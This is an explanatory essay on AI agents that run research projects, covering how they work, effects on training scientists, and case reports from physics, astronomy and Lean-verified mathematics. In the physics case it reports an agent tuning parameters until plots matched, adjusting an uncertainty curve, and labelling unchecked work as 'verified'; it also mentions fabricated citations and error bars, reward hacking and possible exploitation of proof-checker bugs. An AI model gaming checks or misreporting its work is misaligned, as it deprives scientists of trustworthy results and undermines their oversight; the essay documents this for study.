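# AI agents that run whole research projects: benefits, the training of scientists, and dependence on private providers

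## What research agents are and how scientists have been trained

A research agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools (files, a place to run code, a search engine) that works through many steps towards a research result. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can write a program, run it, see from the output that something went wrong and try again, for minutes or days. Scientists now use agents to search the literature, clean data, fit models, check derivations and draft papers. A few systems, such as Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, go from an idea to a finished manuscript without a person doing any of the steps.

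Students used to do much of this work, and doing it was a large part of how they became scientists. A few companies own most of the models that now do it. Agents therefore raise questions about how scientists will be trained and how much research will depend on these companies, as well as what science gains.

Efforts to automate science began before language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces them to DENDRAL, a 1960s Stanford program that inferred molecular structures from chemical measurements, and to Adam, a robot of the 2000s that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, then chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them. King, who worked on Adam, considers it the first machine to discover something new in this way. But Adam worked only in one narrow domain. A language model is trained on text about most of science and can write its own programs,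 so the same agent can study both stream temperatures and galaxies.

### How an agent works

The model takes in text and produces text, but it can't open a file or run a program on its own. The scaffold is the software around the model that lets it act. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and feeds the result back as more text. Scaffolds also hold the plan and the memory, and they can start further agents to share the work. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

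In the loop, the model reads the goal and writes a plan, then picks an action, such as opening a data file. The scaffold performs the action and returns the result, which may be a table or an error message. The model reads the result, revises the plan if necessary and picks the next action. The loop continues until the model reports that the goal is met, the budget runs out or a person stops it.

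A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called the context window and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Performance declines well before the window is full. The model relates every token to every other, so a text ten times as long has a hundred times as many pairs of tokens. Anthropic explains that this spreads the model's attention thinly, and its recall of any single detail becomes less accurate as the text grows.

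A long project won't fit in any model's context window. The model can summarise the work so far and start again from the summary. The scaffold can also give a sub-task to a second agent, which starts with an empty window and may read tens of thousands of tokens but send back only one or two thousand. The main agent can also keep notes in a file and reread them later.

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) gives an example of such notes. Over a few days, an agent at Anthropic wrote a program that predicts the statistics of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. One file held the plan, which the agent could edit. A second file served as lab notes and included failed approaches, so that later sessions would not repeat them. The agent also had an established program to check its numbers against. Without such a reference, an agent cannot tell whether it is making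 progress. Even with one, this agent made elementary mistakes, and for a while it tested its code at only a single setting of the parameters, where many bugs could not show up.

Scaffolds become outdated quickly because engineers design them around the weaknesses of a particular model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that assumptions about those weaknesses go stale as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, tended to end tasks early as it neared the limit of its context window, so the company's engineers gave the scaffold context resets that later models may not need.

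### An invented example

Suppose an ecologist has 14 years of hourly temperature readings from 40 streams, half of them under trees and half in the open. She asks an agent to find out whether the open streams have warmed faster and to write a short report with one figure.

The agent lists the files, looks at the first lines of each and writes a plan to merge them, fit a trend to every stream and compare the two groups. It writes a script, which crashes because some files put the day before the month and others do the reverse. The agent reads the error message, adds a rule for the dates and runs the script again. Now every stream has a trend, but one of them appears to have cooled by forty degrees. The agent prints the readings from that stream, finds a drop from about 54 to about 12 within an hour, and works out that somebody had switched the logger from Fahrenheit to Celsius. It converts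 the early readings and adds a line to its notes file. Later the context window fills up and the scaffold opens a new one, where the agent reads the notes and so doesn't have to work out the unit change again. It draws the figure and drafts a report on its finding that the open streams have warmed twice as fast as the shaded ones.

The ecologist reads the draft and doesn't believe it. She has waded out to these loggers and knows that in a dry summer the water in the open streams falls below them, leaving them to record air temperature. Dry summers have become more common, so some of the apparent warming comes from loggers that were out of the water. This isn't recorded in the files. The agent caught the forty-degree error because the number was absurd, but this number looked reasonable and even fitted what she had expected to find. She tells the agent to throw out the weeks in which the readings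 swing between day and night as widely as air temperature does. The agent reruns the analysis, and the gap between the groups shrinks.

She was doing supervision, which is the choosing, checking and correcting that a scientist does while an agent carries out the work. She could do it in a minute only because she had once done the fieldwork.

### A scale of delegation

The ecologist could have handed over less than this, or more.

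| Delegation | What the agent does | What the scientist does | The stream project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with single tasks | Answers a question, finds papers, writes a piece of code | Everything else | She writes the analysis and asks a model to fix the date problem |
| Supervised agent | Runs the analysis, reads results, revises, drafts | Sets the question, checks, corrects | As told above |
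| End-to-end system | Goes from idea to finished paper | At most names a topic beforehand and judges the paper afterwards | The system picks its own question about the streams, and she first sees a complete manuscript |

*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the finer scales of AI involvement in research, based on the tools that mathematicians and machine-learning researchers use. Level 0 is research without AI. At level 1 the AI is a consultant that answers questions in a chat window, and at level 2 it is a typist that produces code or text for the researcher to review. At level 3 it is a collaborator that carries out one task at a time, including running the code, and the researcher reviews each result before assigning the next task. At level 4 the agent works through a research plan for hours or days, keeping a report and a to-do list, while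 the researcher checks in occasionally and changes the priorities. The paper's longest session without human intervention ran for over 20 hours. The scale stops at level 4 because Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues want the researcher to remain the principal investigator.

King goes further, to a level 5 system that chooses important problems for itself. The levels measure how little people intervene. King distinguishes this from quality, since a level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work.

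Level numbers are not comparable across scales. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) puts The AI Scientist at level 4, the top level, which means that a system's results feed into its next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts the same system at only level 2, because people still have the authority to accept or reject its output. Perhaps for this reason, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) uses only three levels, called tool, analyst and scientist.

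A single project also usually spans more than one level. *ZGCM-1* (2026), an account of building an open language model with the help of agents, reports that running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4 on its own five-level scale, while designing the architecture and learning algorithm reached only level 2. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, found much the same split in the literature up to June 2026, with agents doing best where a task is structured and something outside the model can check the answer, and worst where a task requires novelty or scientific judgement.

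It also matters when a person can step in. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 systems by the main point at which human feedback enters. Seven take feedback only after the output is complete, four take it on the plan, four take it between phases of the work, and four let a person interrupt at any moment. The same team gave an agent running on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, a tool for asking its user questions and encouraged it to use the tool. The agent used it once in ten research tasks. Ten tasks with one small model are thin evidence, but a supervisor would be unwise to wait for an agent to ask questions. *Agentic AI in Research*, a guide from Harvard's Kempner Institute, recommends setting review points in advance, giving every loop a budget and a stopping rule, and reserving fuller autonomy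 for well-defined, low-stakes tasks.

### How people have learned to do research

Most people learn research by doing it rather than from lectures. A doctoral student typically gets a project that the supervisor thinks is solvable, often a variation on something the group has done before. The student then does the routine work, which scientists often call grunt work: coding, debugging, cleaning data, standard calculations and first drafts. For the social sciences, *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) lists running regressions, coding interviews, writing literature reviews and responding to reviewers, and adds that agents can now do all of these tasks. The supervisor notices the student's mistakes and explains them, and after some years the student learns to notice them before the supervisor does.

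The work therefore produces both a result and a trained researcher. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), a study of doctoral researchers, calls this a dual function and points out that AI may affect the two differently. An agent can improve the result while the student learns less from the work.

Much of what the student learns is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people gain by practice and can't fully write down. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives the examples of coaxing a cell line into growing and getting a simulation to run well. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, adds a sense of what deserves a second look, because only somebody who has dealt with failed runs and imperfect data can tell when a result is odd. The ecologist's dry loggers are an example. The idea predates language models. Marie (2008),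 in *Postgraduate science research skills*, urged universities to teach research students how much tacit knowledge matters.

The same knowledge is hard for a model to get. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that the expertise people acquire by doing research never reaches the published papers from which models learn, and that if agents do all the research, people will eventually lack that expertise too. Google DeepMind is a little more hopeful that models can get this knowledge, since scientists can now write "skills", short instruction files that pass some of their know-how to an agent.

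It is less clear how much of the routine work a person has to do to learn from it. Mishra-Sharma, who did not specialize in the physics of that Big Bang program, reports learning a surprising amount of it by reading the agent's log and looking up whatever was unfamiliar. But this is the experience of one trained researcher with good habits for finding things out. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* gives an example in which doing the work by hand matters. Difference-in-differences is a method that compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group, and it assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the policy. Unlike a student who only knows how to run the package, one who has worked through a difficult case by hand can tell when an agent's code tests that assumption wrongly.

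### Deskilling and never-skilling

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a tool now does the work. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. The ecologist would be deskilled if she stopped visiting her streams and slowly forgot what goes wrong there. Her student, who began with the agent and has never seen a logger, would be a case of never-skilling.

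People used the word "deskilling" about other technologies long before the AI tools discussed here existed. Its pairing with "never-skilling" comes from writing on medicine and AI, but sources disagree about its origin. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol, while *From authoring to editing* takes the pair from a framework by Abdulnour and colleagues. Both papers add a third danger, mis-skilling, in which people learn the tool's errors as if they were correct. *AI In Dental Education* associates deskilling with experienced clinicians and never-skilling with trainees, a division that also fits senior scientists and doctoral students.

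Deskilling and never-skilling require different evidence. Testing people before and after they use a tool can reveal deskilling. Never-skilling causes no measurable drop, because the person never had the skill, so it shows only when someone takes the tool away or compares people who trained with it against people who trained without it. A professor's success with an agent is therefore weak evidence about students. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) note in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* that today's senior researchers learned the foundations when people still did these tasks by hand.

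Their essay, in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, is a convenient short list of what people hope for and fear. The hopes are mostly about time. One laboratory robot can spend up to six hours overnight cleaning electrodes, a chore that would otherwise eat a scientist's day (and that probably teaches very little after the first time). The fears are these:

- errors and biases that find their way into policy
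- a responsibility gap, where nobody is fully answerable for a mistake
- the loss of entry-level jobs in which people learn the trade
- deskilling
- agents that reach their goal by improper means, including reward hacking, which is meeting the letter of a test while defeating its purpose
- results that no human can verify
- fewer people with the competence and courage to challenge a finding or report misconduct

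Hosseini and colleagues accept that scientists can give up some skills, as they gave up the slide rule, but not critical reasoning, clear communication or imagination. They suggest that scientists might avoid fully automating some entry-level work, such as experiments on protein interactions or the analysis of qualitative data, so that trainees still learn from it. Their claims rest on argument, and they call for empirical studies of the effects of delegation. Their list omits dependence on the companies that own the models.

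### Closed and open-weight models

A provider is a company that trains a model and sells access to it. Most of the leading models are closed, which means they can be used only on the provider's terms, and the provider does not publish the training data or the weights (the billions of numbers that make up the trained model). A scientist sends a request over the internet and gets an answer, but can't keep a copy of the model. Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model and run it for as long as they like, although its developer may still keep the training data secret.

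In late 2026 the strongest closed models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also supply popular programs for running them as agents. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind.

Access to a closed model can depend on the purpose of the research. Anthropic's *Glossary* for Claude Science, its product for researchers, defines a "use case" as a research purpose that the company has approved for an organisation under a verification programme for the life sciences. Google DeepMind, itself a seller, expects laboratories to spend more on agents in total even as the price of a given capability falls. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) compares the situation to early factories, where a few owners held the machinery and production followed their priorities. The comparison is loose, since a laboratory can at least change suppliers, and the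 scaffold that Zimmer and colleagues published works with any leading model.

### Three questions and the evidence on them

The first question is what science gains from research agents, and the evidence on this is limited. Scientists who have handed a project to an agent can describe what happened in detail, but they are usually experts, so their experience may not be typical, and they are more tempted to publish successes than failures. Trials of end-to-end systems produce scores only for the tasks their designers chose. Tests of behaviour can show that an agent sometimes fabricates a result or games an instruction, but it is harder to tell from them how often this happens in an ordinary laboratory.

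The basic worry about training, as stated in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), is that a field that stops training junior researchers will have no experienced ones a generation later. Economic models can be used to work out when a field would make that mistake, given their assumptions. Experiments can isolate a tool's effect on learning, but they seldom last for years, as a doctorate does. Dissertations, journal submissions and surveys cover real careers, but in them a tool's effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed in the same years.

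The evidence on dependence is largely incidents in which a provider changed a model or restricted access to it, and comparisons between closed and open-weight models. An incident proves that something can happen but is weak evidence of how likely it is. The behaviour tests are also relevant here, because a scientist using a closed model can't inspect it and has to judge it by what it does.

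## Reports by scientists who handed projects to an agent

Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, spent the last two weeks of December 2025 supervising an agent as he would a student. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running its models with access to files and a command line, and it used Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic has since released several stronger models. The project produced a paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026). Schwartz also wrote a frank account of how the paper came about, *Vibe physics*, which he published on Anthropic's website in March 2026.

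### A physics paper in two weeks

Schwartz chose the kind of problem that second-year theory students at Harvard get as a first project. He could check every step, and a model that failed at it would have no chance with the open-ended problems that older students work on.

The problem concerns the debris that flies out when an electron and a positron collide. The C-parameter describes the shape of the spray with one number, which is 0 if everything leaves in two opposite directions and 1 if it leaves evenly in all directions. If only three particles come out, with energies x₁, x₂ and x₃ in units of half the total energy (so that they add up to 2), then

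C = 6(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃) / (x₁x₂x₃)

C is largest, at 3/4, when all three energies are 2/3 and the particles fly apart at 120 degrees. In the simplest calculation, the distribution of C therefore drops from a finite height to zero at 3/4. Physicists call this edge a Sudakov shoulder. The next approximation allows a fourth particle, which fills in the region above 3/4, but close to the edge its prediction goes to infinity like the square of the logarithm of C − 3/4. Resummation fixes this by adding up the largest terms from every order of the approximation, which together give a smooth curve. It first requires a factorization formula, which splits the prediction into parts for the initial high-energy collision, each of the three jets of particles, and the soft (low-energy) radiation around them.

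Schwartz first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then tested whether any series of prompts would work. Under the rules he set, he could give Claude Code only text. He could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work by OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini if it also came from text prompts alone. The three models each drafted a plan, and the merged plan had 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote the result of each task to a separate file so that it could look it up later.

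The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours. By the end of the third day Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional and its curves agreed with the simulations, but Schwartz had yet to read it closely.

### What went wrong and what caught it

Some of the errors were careless. After seven of the fourteen tasks in the first stage, Claude reported that it was ready for the second, and Schwartz had to point out that it had skipped the rest. When he told it to compare the draft with its notes, it found formulas that didn't match.

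Less excusably, where theory and simulation disagreed, Claude had sometimes changed parameters until the plots matched, without looking for the cause. Schwartz found this out when he pressed it about a term containing ln 3 that seemed wrong to him, and it replied that it had been "just masking the problem".

The uncertainty plot was the worst case. A resummed prediction depends slightly on three energy scales (hard, jet and soft) that the physicist has to choose, and the standard way to show the uncertainty is to vary all three and draw the band that the resulting curves cover. Schwartz asked for this, but Claude dropped the hard variations as too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. By then Schwartz had repeatedly asked it to look for further mistakes, and it was no longer finding any. The plot looked as he had hoped, and so much like the correct one he eventually published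 that no reader could have told them apart by eye. From then on he checked every step himself.

Schwartz also asked Claude to confirm that its formulas, when expanded, reproduced the known results of the ordinary approximation. Claude produced "verification" documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper, with plausible reasons for them. More generally, it wrote "verified" about things it had not checked. Schwartz got further by demanding a line-by-line check and by repeating the question until nothing new turned up, since Claude tended to stop after finding one error. He also added a rule to its standing instructions that it must either show a calculation or admit that it didn't know, which helped a little.

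One of the unsupported steps was the draft's claim, made without a derivation, that soft radiation raises C in proportion to its energy. Schwartz thought the setup looked wrong and told Claude to start from scratch. The effect turned out to depend on the square of the momentum out of the plane of the three jets. The abstract of the finished paper attributes the step in the distribution at 3/4 to this quadratic behaviour.

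The most serious error was in the factorization formula, because everything after it depended on it. Claude had copied part of the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The result looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first too. He took hours to work out that this was the problem. He then got it fixed with one short prompt, telling Claude that its "collinear sector" (the part for the jets) was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did that and recalculated the rest. Probably only someone able to derive the formula could have written that prompt, and the astrophysicist Minas Karamanis bases his own interpretation of the project on this point.

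Standard checks in the field exposed most of the remaining bugs. For example, a physical prediction must not depend on the arbitrary scale used to calculate it, and a resummed formula must agree with the ordinary one where both are valid. Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks to apply. Claude then took about five minutes to do a check that might have taken a student two weeks the first time.

Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations, which were written out in much more detail than in the paper. The models caught each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral, which Claude then incorporated. The abstract slightly overstates Claude's role by crediting it with all the calculations. In a few places, all three models missed terms. None could correctly apply MS-bar, a common convention for subtracting infinities, so a stray log(4π) remained until Schwartz found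 it. Models that have learned from much the same textbooks can share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who worked separately.

Schwartz also had his own results to check the model's against. He did his own calculations alongside the project and kept them from the model, according to *The 'atomic bomb' of AI-driven science* (Pattison, 2026), a report on a Harvard panel in April 2026.

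He wanted to list Claude as a co-author. The preprint server's rules forbid this because a model can't take responsibility, and he came to agree. In the paper, he takes sole responsibility for its content. This closes the responsibility gap that worried Hosseini and colleagues, at least when the supervisor has checked everything.

### Was it ten times faster?

Schwartz estimates that the project, which took two weeks with Claude, would have taken him three to five months without AI, and one to two years with a second-year student. He concludes that Claude sped up his research tenfold, which is near the top of the range of about 6 to 11 implied by his estimate for working without AI. Compared with his estimate for working with a student, the speedup would be 26 to 52 times.

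Those are calendar times. The appendix on Anthropic's page lists 270 sessions, 110 versions of the draft, about 36 million tokens, around 40 hours of computing time for simulations, and 50 to 60 hours of human oversight. It also lists 51,248 messages, or about fifteen per minute of oversight, so most presumably passed between the model and its tools. If the three to five months had been full-time work at 40 hours a week, that would be roughly 9 to 17 times the hours spent on oversight. But few professors can work on one project for three months without interruption, and it is unclear whether the oversight hours include his own check calculations.

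The bigger weakness is that nobody did the project without AI, so both comparisons are one expert's guesses, on a problem he picked because he was confident he could solve it. He is also an enthusiast. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) describes a talk that same March in which he predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. And the company that sells the model published his account. Still, the essay reports many faked results, which would be odd in an advertisement, and a speed-up of several times seems believable for this kind of problem. Bernstein (2026), in *AI*, was already estimating his own speed-up with Claude Code at three times when he read the essay.

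The comparison with a student should also count training, because after one or two years the student would have produced a paper and become a physicist ready to do the next one. Schwartz acknowledges that this kind of grunt work is one of the main ways graduate students learn, and says in the same sentence that delegating it was a relief.

He has not published ten times as many papers either. By March 2026 he was using language models in all his research, usually with four or five projects open at once. When people asked why he wasn't writing a paper every two weeks, he answered that he was learning a great deal and attempting ambitious problems, and that most of these attempts fail.

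In May 2026, however, the physicist Jacques Distler wrote in *Code* (2026) that he was "only moderately impressed" by the newer Claude Opus 4.7's physics. For him, the high point so far had been when it answered that it didn't know.

### Moving the checks into programs

By October 2026 Schwartz had changed how he worked. *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) presents a collection of programs for exact calculation that any agent can run and add to. Schwartz still sets the targets and the standards. The model plans the calculation, chooses the programs and writes any that are missing, but the programs compute every number, and "no result rests on the model's judgment". The uncertainty plot shows why he would want that rule.

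The main test case is Feynman integrals, which physicists have to solve to predict what happens in particle collisions. A formula for such an integral is hard to find and easy to check. The toolkit's main method for finding one goes roughly like this:

1. Work out where the integral can become infinite, which can be read off from the diagram of the collision and limits the functions that may appear in the answer.
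2. Write down the most general combination of those functions, with unknown coefficients.
3. Use symmetries and other exact conditions to cut the unknowns down to between a hundred and a thousand.
4. Calculate the integral numerically to very high precision at some sample points.
5. Search for the exact constants that fit those values.

Schwartz accepts the formula only if it matches a separate numerical calculation to at least 30 digits at points not used to find it. This test prevents the agent from adjusting a result until it looks right, as it can with a curve. He has obtained formulas for thirty integrals, twenty-four by this method and six by solving the integrals' differential equations from a known starting value. Fifteen of the formulas were already in the literature, and all of them agree with the published versions. He found no earlier calculation of the other fifteen. As he points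 out, this numerical evidence is not a proof.

Two other safeguards deal with errors that leave no trace in the output. A search program with a bug may skip some of the cases and report that it found nothing, which looks the same as a true negative. Schwartz therefore plants a known answer among the cases and checks whether the program finds it. The second safeguard is ball arithmetic, in which every number carries a proven bound on its error. In his example, the hundredth term of a sequence is slightly above 6, but ordinary computer arithmetic gives 100 with no warning. Ball arithmetic at the same precision shows that none of the digits is certain, and the program then adds precision until they are.

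In one case the toolkit produced a proof. Since 1939 mathematicians had wondered whether an integral that describes a random walk on a cubic lattice has a simple formula when the walker moves at different rates in the three directions. In the known special cases, the integral is a product of two functions called complete elliptic integrals. Any such product satisfies a differential equation of order 4, but the simplest equation that the general integral satisfies has order 5 and does not factor into equations of lower order, so no formula of that type exists. Anyone can confirm the central identity by differentiation, without the model.

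Schwartz hopes to apply these methods to genetics, ecology and statistics, and he describes the toolkit as easy to use even for people who don't fully understand how its programs work. The December project gives some reason for caution. A 30-digit test can catch numerical errors but not faulty premises. For example, an evolutionary tree could be calculated exactly from an assumption about mutation that doesn't hold for the species in it. Schwartz wrote the work on evolutionary trees with Edwards and Lewis, and the *BootLoops* paper leaves most results outside physics to companion papers. AI wrote the package except for the existing public programs it includes. Anthropic paid for the project, though Schwartz notes that the company does not endorse the results.

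Other physicists have started to cite this work. *Agent-guided construction of Feynman integral bases* (November 2026) cites *BootLoops*, the C-parameter paper and another paper by Schwartz, on black-hole scattering.

### Seven first-year students in Arizona

A few months before Schwartz began, a professor and seven first-year doctoral students tried something similar in a graduate course on galaxies at the University of Arizona. *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the course, which ran in the autumn of 2025. Each student had to find an open question about galaxies, answer it with the help of language models and write a paper, ideally one good enough to submit to a journal. By the end of the semester every student had a draft with new results, but none of the drafts was ready to submit.

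The models gave false citations, links or summaries about 20% of the time. That figure appears to come from one student's estimate that references and summaries were entirely right in "maybe 80%" of cases, but several others complained of the same problem. When one student asked for the uncertainties of some measurements, the models often made up any unpublished ones as 10% of the measured value. They also wrote code to download data from archives that do not exist.

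Another student simulated triple stars disturbed by a passing clump of dark matter and kept getting impossible results, because the AI model had mixed parameters from two different papers when describing the Milky Way's gravity. The mistake was much like Claude's use of a factorization formula from another system, and was found in a similar way, when the student saw that the results were unreasonable and investigated. The student advised others to understand what an AI model is doing before using it to extend their code, because otherwise they won't be able to fix errors that the model can't fix itself.

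The students' answers on whether the models had saved them time were mixed:

| Student | Earlier research on galaxies | Hours with the models | Did they save time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A few per stage | Yes, overall |
| 2 | No | 3–4 | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | About 30 | No, they wasted it, but next time may go better |
| 4 | No | About 3 | No |
| 5 | Yes | 6–8 | Not much |
| 6 | No | 5–6 | They gave quick but imperfect results |
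| 7 | Yes | About 10 | In certain cases, such as quick plots |

Zabludoff and colleagues summarize this as about half of the students saying yes. The two clearest yeses came from students who were new to galaxy research, and none of the three experienced students gave a clear yes. Beginners may have had more to gain, since the models could save them weeks of background reading. They may also have been less able to spot the models' mistakes. With only seven students, the difference could easily be due to chance.

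Expertise surely explains some of the difference between how Schwartz and the class fared, but too much else differed for it to explain everything. Most of the students used the models for five to ten hours, largely for single tasks. Schwartz spent 50 to 60 hours with an agent that could run its own code and keep its own notes. The students also had to find a question in a field that was mostly new to them, while he picked one that he knew he could answer. Some of their complaints are out of date. In 2025, a model in a chat window often couldn't fetch a table from an archive, which agents now do routinely. Invented error bars may still be a problem, since Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar with far better tools.

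The students also reported what they had learned, which Schwartz's account could not cover. One had learned little from the models and most from reading the original papers. Another disliked that the models kept suggesting the next step, and worried that less experienced people would simply accept each suggestion. A third would keep models out of the thinking about what science to do, because "otherwise what's the point of writing a paper?"

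### Proofs that a computer can check

Schwartz spent hours checking whether a formula was right. In pure mathematics a computer can now do much of that work. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model writes out the definitions, the statement and every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the ones before. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof of this kind goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could check it by hand, but there are far too many steps.

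On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, which gives the tightest possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code instead of an ordinary paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). The code ran to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

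Nobody could have supervised that work by reading it. Yet within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, for four reasons. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement. And several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

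The last point matters because a checker can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026, and that some people began to wonder whether an agent would exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent attempt this unless asked to. Still, he had just written a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the communities used it on Alpöge's code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he compiled every file at the University of Waterloo, listed the axioms the proof depends on (only Lean's standard three) and ran two independent kernels, with no errors. He later confirmed a version that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had cut to about 76,000 lines.

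In August, Claude had improved a bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, as Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reported. Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, went through the August work to understand it, while Claude and another colleague wrote a Lean version. In November, by contrast, the certificate came first, and the proof is still not fully understood. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems. His second version, from November 22, has 265 pages and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

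A supervisor with a Lean proof therefore doesn't need to follow it, but does need to know exactly what it proves, which is easy to get wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, warns that people should run some tests on AI-written code before believing it, and that nobody had yet done so systematically for many of these papers. According to a passage from the blog quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who checked only that the code compiled would have been wrong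 about what it proved. The check is still worth having, since three of the papers contained a sign error and had to be retracted, and none of them had Lean code.

This also helps reconcile two very different pieces of advice. *Claude Code for the Working Mathematician* (2026), a guide from July, compares Claude to a good-natured graduate student of no special talent, whom one wouldn't trust to prove anything nontrivial. In November, Taylor (2026) explained in *Lean for the working mathematician* how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can have it verify their papers in Lean. The models had improved in between, but the advice doesn't really conflict, because a mathematician doesn't have to trust the model that wrote a proof if Lean checks it.

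Google DeepMind's result of December 2, 2026 involved a similar division of labour. It concerns class groups, which measure how far a number system departs from unique factorization into primes. The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts how often each class group occurs. Radar Digital reported that a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 proved one case of the conjecture under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems. Alpöge also guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Because these proofs were formally checked, people can trust them without trusting the agents, but specialists still chose the problems and steered the early work.

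Most sciences can't use this method to catch the errors that matter most to them. In the invented example, Lean could certify every step of the ecologist's trend calculation even if the data still included readings from the dry loggers.

### Successes without a count of attempts

The reports are strong evidence of what an agent can do, because one success is enough to prove that it can do something. They are also good evidence about kinds of failure. Schwartz had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often Claude misled him, and scientists in other fields can look for the same problems: a plot that looks suspiciously good, a verification that contains no calculation, or a formula borrowed from a neighbouring problem.

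These reports can't show how large the gain usually is. At the Harvard panel that Pattison describes, scientists also spoke of scanning brain tissue seven times faster and of 198,000 lines of code for a question in string theory, but readers can learn little from a list of successes about the projects that failed. Schwartz mentions that most of his ambitious attempts fail but doesn't elaborate. It can also be hard to establish how much of a success was due to the agent, as in the dispute over the CRISPR-like enzyme system that Claude agents found in 2026.

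The Arizona class is the exception, because all seven students answered the same questions whether or not their projects had gone well. Its results were also the most modest. To find out how often agents succeed, researchers have to choose the tasks beforehand and count every attempt.

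## Trials of systems that go from idea to finished paper

An end-to-end system can write dozens of papers, so researchers can count its failures as well as its successes. The best documented system is Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. *Nature* published the article in March 2026, but the models in the article date from 2023 to 2025. The system does research only on machine learning, where a computer can run the whole experiment.

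### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

A person names a subfield or a broad theme, and a language model generates an archive of research ideas for it, each with a title, a hypothesis and an experiment plan. In the older version of the system, which starts from human-written code, the model is prompted to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student" and also grades its own ideas for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and discards ideas that are too similar to published work.

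The newer version writes its own code and improves it by tree search. Each node of the tree is one experiment, with its plan, code and results. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, writes the code, and the system runs it for up to an hour. If the code crashes, the node counts as buggy. If it runs, the system plots the results and sends the plots to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images. If GPT-4o finds a problem, even an unclear label, the node also counts as buggy. The system then chooses several nodes to extend at the same time. Sometimes it tries to repair a buggy node, and otherwise it tries to improve on a working one that GPT-4o rates as promising.

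The search has four stages: get a basic version working, tune its settings, run the main experiments, and remove or change parts of the method to see which matter. After each stage, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from that node alone.

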